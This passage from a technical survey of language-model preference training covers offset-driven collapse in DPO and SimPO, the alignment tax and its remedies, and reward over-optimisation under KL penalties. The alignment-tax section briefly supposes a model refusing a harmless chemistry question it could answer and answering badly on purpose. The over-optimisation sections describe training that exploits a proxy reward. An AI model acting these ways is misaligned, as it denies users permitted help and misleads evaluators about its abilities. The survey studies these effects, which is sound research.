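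Developers normally do far less preference training than eighteen passes, so the figure of 14 overstates the risk in practice. A collapse by this definition also doesn't always ruin the visible text. Qwen2.5-0.5B put 94% of the released probability on one token, but only about 8% of its samples were degenerate by the usual repetition counts. Those counts can miss a problem, for example when the dominant token takes over only after the answer ends.

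Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest exception. The log-probability of its dispreferred answers fell by over 30 nats per token in 18 passes, but the model stayed nearly as fluent as before. The other two exceptions were trained for at most nine passes.

### Adding and removing the offset

When Li and colleagues added only the offset $\bar b$ to the original model's hidden states, the collapse token became the most likely token at nearly every position of the dispreferred answers. Adding only the residuals rarely did this. They also added the offset while an untouched model was generating text, and the collapse token dominated on every held-out prompt. Adding random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

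Subtracting the offset from the collapsed Llama-2-7B repaired its text:

| What they subtracted | Degenerate samples |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100% |
| Only the boost to "textt" | 22% |
| Half of the offset | 0% |
| All of the offset | 7% |

Without the boost to "textt", the model switched to a rare Cyrillic token that the offset also favoured. The repaired model wrote normal text, but it had never learned the answer format from the training data and didn't use it.

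Part of this result follows from the output layer being linear. Adding $\bar b$ adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and a token that gains enough must end up with the highest score. The main finding is that preference training produces this kind of shift by itself, and that the shift is enough to cause the collapse without any position-specific changes.

How large the offset must be to cause collapse depends on the original model. Li and colleagues divide the offset's boost to a token by the lead that the original model's top choice had over it, and call the ratio the *dose*. If the lead was 20 nats and the boost is 30, the dose is 1.5. Across 510 snapshots of models in training, no token took over most positions while its median dose was below 1. Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 without collapsing, so a dose above 1 isn't always sufficient. Rare tokens with unusually long output rows tend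 to get the largest boosts, but on UltraFeedback, Llama-2-7B collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf".

### How far each loss keeps pushing

A logistic ranking loss always pushes two scores apart, but once $\beta$ times the margin reaches 5, the push is only about 1% as strong as at a margin of zero. Li and colleagues call the corresponding margin per token the loss's *demand*.

- For the per-token loss it is $5/\beta$, which at $\beta=0.12$ is about 42 nats.
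- SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ raises it to $(5+\gamma)/\beta$. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=2.5$, that is 2.4 nats.
- Standard DPO sums over the whole answer, so the demand is $5/(\beta|y|)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens, that is about 0.3 nats.

A required margin of 42 is extreme. Log-probabilities can't rise above zero, so the preferred answer can typically gain only a few nats per token, and nearly all of the margin must come from making the dispreferred answer less likely.

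The table shows runs on UltraFeedback. The last column shows how often a public reward model scored a run's answers higher than those of its starting model. Except where marked, the starting model was a base model with no instruction training.

| Loss | Passes | Demand | Length of offset | Dose | Degenerate samples | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token | 3 | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
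| Per-token with a reference model | 3 | 42 | 79 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all weights | 3 | 2.4 | 65 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights | 9 | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3 | 3.0 | 33 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 9 | 3.0 | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| Standard DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| Standard DPO | 9 | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

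Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference. The reference model changes the point from which the loss measures the margin, but not how large a margin the loss pushes for. It therefore doesn't explain why DPO avoided the problem here.

SimPO's low win rate after three passes has a different cause. Its samples turned into strings of unrelated words, which repetition counts don't detect, and adding SimPO's offset to the base model didn't reproduce those strings. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned model prevented a collapse within nine passes. However, the offset still more than doubled between three and nine passes, and the answers became worse than the starting model's.

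Demand isn't the whole explanation either. With $\beta=10$, the per-token loss has a demand of only 0.5, close to DPO's, but its text still degraded in the same way as SimPO's. Conversely, Li and colleagues ran DPO with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, giving a demand of about 92, yet the dose stayed below 1. Summing over the answer instead of averaging seems to protect the model in some further way.

### Penalising the offset

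Remedies for likelihood displacement act on the probabilities of particular answers, and they didn't stop the collapse. After nine passes through the driving data with a supervised term, N-DPO or DPO-Positive, Llama-2-7B still had 71% to 81% of the released probability on one token.

Li and colleagues instead act on the shift. They subtract the current offset from the hidden states before scoring the dispreferred answers, so the loss can no longer fall because the offset boosts some unrelated token. They also add one or both of these penalties:

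$$\lambda_{\text{norm}}\|\bar b\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_{\text{loud}}\,\kappa\log\sum_v e^{(W\bar b)_v/\kappa}$$

The first keeps the offset short. The second is a smooth version of the largest boost the offset gives to any token, so it permits a long offset if no token gets a large boost. Training on the driving data also kept the supervised term.

| Model and method | Passes | Largest share of released probability on one token | Degenerate samples | Pairs ranked correctly |
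| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, offset control | 9 | 20% | 6–12% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, offset control | 3 | 15% | 3% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, offset control | 9 | 8% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, offset control | 9 | 13% | 7% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B, supervised term only | 9 | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B, N-DPO | 9 | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO-Positive | 9 | 81% | 24% | 96% |

All four models had collapsed at these budgets or earlier without treatment. Offset control prevented it at almost no cost in ranking accuracy.

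The benefit for the generated text is less clear. Of the Llama-2-7B runs in the table, the one with only a supervised term had the fewest degenerate samples. On UltraFeedback, offset control with a full-strength supervised term won 65% of comparisons with the base model, and the supervised term alone won 64%. Subtracting the offset and penalising its largest boost, without a supervised term, won only 17%. So the penalties stop one token from dominating, but the supervised term appears to account for most of the quality.

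The penalties were also insufficient in very long training. In 18-pass runs on two OLMo models, the released probability moved to punctuation and early end-of-text tokens, and the residuals had the effect that the offset had earlier. A further penalty on the residuals solved this for OLMo-3 but not for OLMo-2.

### Better rankings, worse text

Choosing among these models by ranking accuracy would often mean picking a bad one. Across 17 Llama-2-7B runs on UltraFeedback, accuracy on held-out pairs had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the win rate against the base model as judged by one reward model, and −0.79 as judged by another. A model trained with SimPO for nine passes, with all weights trainable, ranked 76% of pairs correctly but won only 7% and 4% of comparisons under the two reward models. A model trained with standard DPO for three passes ranked 63% correctly, little better than the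 base model's 60%, but won 68% and 67%.

One reason is that the ranking test uses fixed answers, which the trained model might almost never write itself. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) raises this objection to offline ranking accuracy in general. In the ECHO runs, win rates were higher when more of the released probability went to the base model's ten most likely tokens.

Better ranking isn't harmful in itself, and the negative correlation comes from comparing different losses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while a model stays close to its reference model. The SimPO runs from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B fit both findings. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% in three passes, with a win rate of 63%, and then to 75% in nine passes, with a win rate of 34%.

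The offset may be a better warning sign of collapse. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that eventually took over had already been among the eight tokens the offset boosted most, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues checked this only after the runs had finished, so nobody has yet used the offset to stop a run before it collapses.

### Ordinary fine-tuning also produces a shift

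An offset can form without preference data. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only to imitate the preferred driving answers, they found an offset of length 56 that was nearly identical for preferred and dispreferred answers. It boosted no token by more than 3.4 nats, and no collapse followed. The ranking loss seems to determine how large the offset grows and its direction.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar shift in the middle layers of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking. They averaged the change in hidden states over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding that average to a model's hidden states as it generated text made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

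When they removed the shift from three small models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two got better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting to whatever the training examples have in common. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples reduced the shift considerably, and broad chat training produced little or no shift. The driving data is also narrow, which may have enlarged the shift there, but Llama-2-7B also collapsed on UltraFeedback, which covers many topics.

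The evidence for a shared direction under standard DPO is weaker. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) report that DPO moved Llama-2-7B's final hidden states almost in parallel across prompts, and most of the shifts had cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. They argue that this follows from the loss, which pushes hidden states along the difference between two output rows. But that difference depends on the pair of tokens, so a common direction requires an extra approximation, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer*. The ECHO measurements also fit the argument poorly, because the DPO offset had a cosine of only 0.07 with the direction that separates preferred from dispreferred answers.

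### Keeping the angles between neurons

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, look for the damage in the weights instead. They treat each column $w_i$ of a weight matrix as a neuron and measure how tightly the neurons' directions crowd together, using *hyperspherical energy*:

$$\mathrm{HE}(W)=\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|},\qquad \hat w_i=\frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|}$$

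The sum counts each pair of neurons twice, so two neurons at right angles contribute 1.4, and two that are 10 degrees apart contribute 11.5. In the first two layers, supervised fine-tuning lowered this energy and DPO raised it, with a larger increase at lower $\beta$. Yang and colleagues suggest that the angles between neurons encode knowledge, and that DPO loses some of it by moving the neurons closer together.

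Their method, RoPO, keeps the DPO loss but restricts the updates. Training can only lengthen or shorten each neuron and rotate all the neurons in a matrix together:

$$w_i'=m_i\,R\,\hat w_i,\qquad R^\top R=I$$

A rotation preserves all the angles, as it did for the planet embeddings, so the energy can't change. RoPO applies a rotation to the query and value matrices of the attention layers and trains only 0.015% of the parameters.

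To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, then on instructions and preferences.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Average accuracy on the eight earlier sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense questions only | 3.4 | 85.0 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 |
| SimPO | 12.7 | 70.5 |
| DPO with LoRA adapters | 9.4 | 85.0 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 |

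SimPO was again much more harmful than DPO, although some low-scoring models had partly lost the ability to follow the question format and wrote out an option's content instead of choosing it. RoPO scored best on both measures. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, it also beat every other method by at least 1.9 points on a win rate that favours shorter answers.

The results don't show that preserving the angles prevented forgetting. DPO with LoRA adapters doesn't preserve them and still kept its accuracy at 85.0%, so training few parameters may be enough. RoPO's rotations are also very restricted, with about 12,000 adjustable numbers for a matrix with 4,096 inputs, while an arbitrary rotation would need 8.4 million. The win rate is stronger evidence for rotation. A similarly small method that adjusts lengths and directions without preserving the angles reached 11.2% on the same test,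 against RoPO's 13.7%.

RoPO might not prevent a common-mode offset. Rotating a weight matrix preserves the relations between its neurons but changes their outputs, and those changes can add up to a shared shift in the final hidden states. Measuring $\bar b$ in a model trained with RoPO would show whether this happens, and requires only the two checkpoints and a few dozen answers.

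## The alignment tax

Training Llama-3-8B with SimPO lowered its accuracy by more than 14 points on commonsense questions it had learned earlier. Researchers call this an *alignment tax*, a loss of general capability caused by fitting a model to preferences. Forgetting is the broader term, because any later training can cause it, including training on text about invented places. Preference training can also reduce a search model's retrieval accuracy, as Bradley–Terry training did for Syntriever, but "alignment tax" usually refers to language models.

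A model can score lower on a task that it is still able to do. A model trained to be cautious may refuse a harmless chemistry question that it could answer, or a model may answer badly on purpose. Researchers can check for this by putting worked examples in the prompt or by briefly retraining the model on the old task. If the score recovers quickly, the model still had most of the ability. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which both methods worked. Most measurements of the tax don't include this check, so they may overstate the loss of ability.

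### History: InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

InstructGPT is an early, well-documented case, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on example answers, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise its score from a reward model. The training included a KL penalty, but the model still got worse at several public benchmarks.

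Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds next-token prediction on the original pretraining text. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, $z$ is a piece of pretraining text, $\beta$ is 0.02 and $\gamma$ is 27.8. This is replay, like the contrastive term in Lean Finder. It used eight pretraining examples for every answer in the reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time.

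The table gives scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

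The pretraining mix recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how much people liked the answers. A stronger KL penalty didn't work nearly as well. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the default left SQuADv2 and DROP below their old scores, and it reduced the reward considerably. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, so it doesn't directly protect the model's behaviour on other kinds of text. The pretraining mix covers a much wider range of text.

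Some of the loss also depended on prompting. On DROP without worked examples, PPO-ptx scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. With examples, the gap shrank to 1.9 points, so PPO-ptx could still do most of what GPT-3 could, but it needed examples of the format first.

### History: averaging the old and new weights

Replay requires the pretraining data, which most people who fine-tune open models don't have. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared methods that work without that data. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then repeatedly generated several answers per prompt and trained on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while commonsense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

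They tried stopping early, penalising changes in weights or outputs, training only LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights from before and after alignment:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Every method reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others, and a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ without further training. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, although the replayed text was up to four times as large as the alignment data. Lin and colleagues note that the replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

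Averaging just the first eight of the model's 26 layers sometimes improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers hold features that both kinds of task use, such as representations of words. They therefore developed a version with a separate averaging ratio for each third of the network, and tested it on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading | Commonsense (%) | Translation |
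| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After averaging, mean α = 0.2 | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |

The gains are small, and the comparison doesn't include scores from before DPO, so it isn't clear how much of the tax they recovered. By the formula, $\alpha=0.2$ keeps 80% of the old weights, so it is surprising that the win rate rose at all. If that result holds more widely, much of the weight change in ordinary DPO training may be unnecessary.

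### BALIGN: choosing pairs that do less damage

These remedies change the training or the finished weights. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) instead try to identify which preference pairs cause the damage. Their method, BALIGN, scores every pair for risk and trains with DPO on the lowest-risk 5%.

They measure *forgetting* as the drop in a model's average score on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), ARC-Challenge (science questions), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They measure *alignment gain* as the rise in the share of held-out preference pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

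The second measure, ranking accuracy, is weak evidence of better behaviour, because models that scored higher on it often wrote worse text in the ECHO experiments. It also uses total log-probabilities, which favour short answers. On the harmlessness data, both starting models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

#### Three features of a risky pair

The first feature is the *reference margin*, the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token under the starting model:

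$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}}=s_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-s_{\text{ref}}(y_l),\qquad s_{\text{ref}}(y)=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred answer and has little to learn from the pair, but DPO still gives it the same weight as every other pair at the start of training. If the margin is large and negative, reversing the preference may take large changes to the model's parameters. Kim and colleagues penalise both cases, but for Llama they give positive margins three times the weight because these did more harm in their tests.

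The second is the difference in length. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens, the dispreferred one has 200, and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The total log-probability falls by 2 for the preferred answer and by 4 for the dispreferred one, so the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598 at $\beta=0.1$, even though both answers have become less likely and the model has learned nothing about which is better.

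The third is how many distinctive words the prompt and preferred answer share with a sample of general-capability data. Kim and colleagues measure this with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. They argue that pairs with little overlap change different parts of the model from those the general data would change, so the new training and the old abilities interfere less with each other.

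To test each feature separately, they sorted the pairs into five equal groups by risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. Each cell shows forgetting first and alignment gain second, both in percentage points.

| Risk group | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
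| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The groups are equal in size, so the number of pairs can't explain these differences. The differences are most striking for the reference margin. Its riskiest fifth led to a loss of 3.48 points, over four times as much as any other fifth, and the model learned least from it. Word overlap predicted how much the model learned but not how much it forgot, which gives little support to the argument about interference. Kaplan and colleagues did find that resemblance increased forgetting in their experiment with place names, but they measured resemblance between hidden states, and word overlap may be too crude a substitute.

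BALIGN favours small reference margins, and this could conflict with Razin and colleagues' filter, which also kept 5% of the pairs. Two similar refusals may well have nearly equal probabilities, so the pair would count as safe under BALIGN but risky by its CHES score.

#### How much comes from training on less data?

The main experiment used the two parts of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from 2022 with about 43,000 pairs on helpfulness and a similar number on harmlessness. The table shows how many points of general capability each model lost, with the alignment gain in brackets.

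| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmlessness | 5.42 (8.67) | 1.08 (7.00) | 0.93 (10.82) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmlessness | 1.49 (8.06) | 0.70 (3.46) | 0.13 (8.37) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, helpfulness | 5.35 (3.76) | 2.09 (3.16) | 0.86 (4.61) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, helpfulness | 2.31 (3.33) | 1.13 (1.92) | 0.38 (3.39) |

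Comparing BALIGN with training on the full data greatly overstates how much selecting pairs reduces forgetting, because BALIGN also trains for fewer steps. Three passes through all the harmlessness pairs take about 1,000 steps, while three passes through 5% of them take about 50. For Llama on that data, picking pairs at random reduced forgetting by 97% as much as BALIGN did. In the other three cases, the figure was between 58% and 73%.

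The remaining differences are small enough for noise to matter. HumanEval has 164 problems, so solving one more raises the five-benchmark average by 0.12 points. On harmlessness, BALIGN beats random selection by 0.15 points for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen, and four extra HumanEval problems account for 0.49 of Qwen's gain. Kim and colleagues also tuned BALIGN's settings separately for each model, using held-out questions from the same benchmarks. BALIGN's advantage is clearer on helpfulness. It is also clearer on alignment gain, where BALIGN beat random selection in all four cases.

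Using less data doesn't guarantee a low tax, though. Selective DPO, another method in the comparison, keeps the pairs that are easiest for similar models to learn. When it was also limited to 5% of the data, Llama's harmlessness score fell by 5.41 points, as much as after training on all the data. Qwen's fell by 3.42, more than twice its drop after training on all the data. This fits the result for reference margins, since the model often already ranks easy pairs correctly.

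Kim and colleagues also varied DPO's $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. Lower values generally gave larger alignment gains but more forgetting. BALIGN had a better trade-off than the other methods throughout this range.

### Does a model forget less when it trains on its own answers?

The answers in HH-RLHF came from older models, not from Llama or Qwen. Training on a fixed collection like this is called *offline*. In *on-policy* training, the current model generates the answers, so they change as it learns.

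Chen and colleagues compared offline and on-policy training on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a number puzzle. Offline models were trained to imitate correct answers from a much larger Llama model. On-policy models were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers per prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Each cell gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

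| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, offline | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, offline | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, but removing it had little effect on forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. The source of the answers mattered more. Training the model to imitate correct answers it had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of this forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step.

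Some of the performance drop after offline training probably reflects changes in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. After offline training on Countdown, Llama's win rate in AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. A win rate that low probably means the model had stopped answering in a usable form.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found less forgetting with on-policy training, and one of their tests included a pairwise loss. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions in four ways:

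- GRPO, which is on-policy and pushes down wrong answers
- an on-policy method that only learns from correct answers
- supervised fine-tuning, which is offline and only learns from correct answers
- SimPO, which is offline and pushes down wrong answers.

Both on-policy methods kept more of the model's earlier abilities, while SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. In this setting, lowering the probability of bad answers didn't explain the forgetting. The SimPO runs took their wrong answers from another model, so they didn't test a pairwise loss on the model's own answers.

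#### Why on-policy training didn't spare InstructGPT

PPO is also on-policy, and Lin and colleagues' method of training on the best of several new answers is roughly so. Both produced a clear tax. The newer experiments rewarded correct answers, while the older ones used a reward model trained on human preferences, and this difference may affect the tax.

The distance between the old behaviour and the new one may also affect how much a model forgets. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model starts with two clusters of answers, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. On-policy training moves the second cluster and leaves the first almost intact. But if the target is far away, or the model starts with only one cluster, on-policy training causes forgetting too. Turning GPT-3 into an assistant required a much larger change in behaviour than making today's instruction-tuned models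 better at puzzles.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy training in terms of KL divergence. When several sets of answers would solve a task equally well, a model that learns from its own answers tends to settle on a set close to what it already produces, while imitation can move it to any of these sets, including ones far from its current behaviour.

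In one experiment, a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits was then trained to label digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many solutions were equally good. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Changes in hidden activations explained 52% to 55%, and changes in weights 34% to 58%.

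Supervised learning forgot even less than reinforcement learning when it was trained on the correct labels with the smallest possible KL divergence. So in this network, what the model learned to output mattered more than the training method.

In language models the relationship is looser. Shenfeld and colleagues could explain 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which corresponds to 27% with a straight-line fit. Their individual runs show why a single threshold wouldn't work:

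| Model | Trained task | Training | KL divergence | Points lost on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | Imitating its own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | Imitating a larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The last model moved over 20 times as far as the first by this measure and forgot nothing. Within each task, GRPO had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, so KL may still be useful for comparing runs on the same data. It is less reliable as a limit on training, as the failure of InstructGPT's stronger penalty also suggests.

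### The size of the tax today

The best current figures are for instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three passes of DPO through about 43,000 older preference pairs lowered their scores by 1.5 to 5.4 points on average, and training on a random 5% of the pairs lowered them by 0.7 to 2.1. The losses varied widely between abilities. After training on all the harmlessness pairs, Llama lost 8.3 points in mathematics, 6.4 in instruction following and 3.1 in general knowledge. Qwen lost 3.3, 2.8 and 0.5 points respectively.

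Frontier models could lose more or less performance than this. In the InstructGPT experiments, the larger model lost more: PPO without the pretraining mix lowered SQuADv2 scores by 17.8 points at 175 billion parameters and 10.8 points at 1.3 billion. But Llama and Qwen are almost the same size and lost very different amounts, so size is a poor predictor. The on-policy experiments also stop at 8 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether their KL result holds for frontier models.

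Measuring the tax in a frontier model would require its scores immediately before and after preference training. Scores for the finished model aren't enough, because developers often combine preference training with further supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. This other training can hide a loss by raising scores on the same benchmarks.

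## Over-optimisation and the limits of staying close to a reference model

Suppose a team trains a model to write summaries that people like. *Over-optimisation* occurs if the summaries get worse while the measured preference score keeps rising. This differs from an alignment tax, where the model gets worse at something else, such as arithmetic. One training run can cause both, but a test of general knowledge detects only the tax. To detect over-optimisation, the team has to judge newly written summaries without relying on the preference score, because it no longer tracks quality.

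*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that over-optimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting. A preference score that is accurate for the kinds of answers people compared can still fail, because training changes which answers the model writes.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its "gold" score stood for true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

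They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ in the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=2.5$ and returns to its starting value at $d=5$. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so it reaches the peak at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $n=60{,}000$.

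If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising with it, by a fixed share of each gain (half, if the noise and true quality had equal variance). The fall in true quality must therefore come from a different kind of error, such as proxy scores that are far too high for certain unusual answers.

Larger proxies and more preference data both raised gold scores. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

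Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

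They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the results don't show whether the rule holds with policy training and human preferences. The bound levels off at high $K$ and never falls, so it explains why further optimisation stops helping but not why it does harm.

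### The same curve without a reward model

DPO's loss defines an implicit score, $\beta\Delta(y)$, which training can over-optimise even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss), each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

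For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately. A length penalty didn't prevent the fall, so the models weren't just exploiting a preference for longer summaries.

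Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact formula.

The preferred answers lost probability both while the summaries were improving and after they started to get worse, so likelihood displacement is not a reliable sign that training has gone too far.

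### What a KL penalty is meant to do

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote, and it is most reliable on similar answers. As training changes the language model, the model writes more answers of other kinds, and some of them get undeservedly high scores. The KL penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward for these answers. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy weights each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

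Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the reward model overrates it by 1 relative to every other answer. Maximising the reward minus the KL penalty raises that probability to about 0.00007 with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.5$, 0.18 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.9998 with $\beta=0.05$. The protection fails abruptly as $\beta$ falls because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Moving all the probability to this answer gives a KL divergence of 11.5 nats. At $\beta=0.05$, the resulting penalty is 0.58 units of reward, which is less than the mistaken gain of 1.

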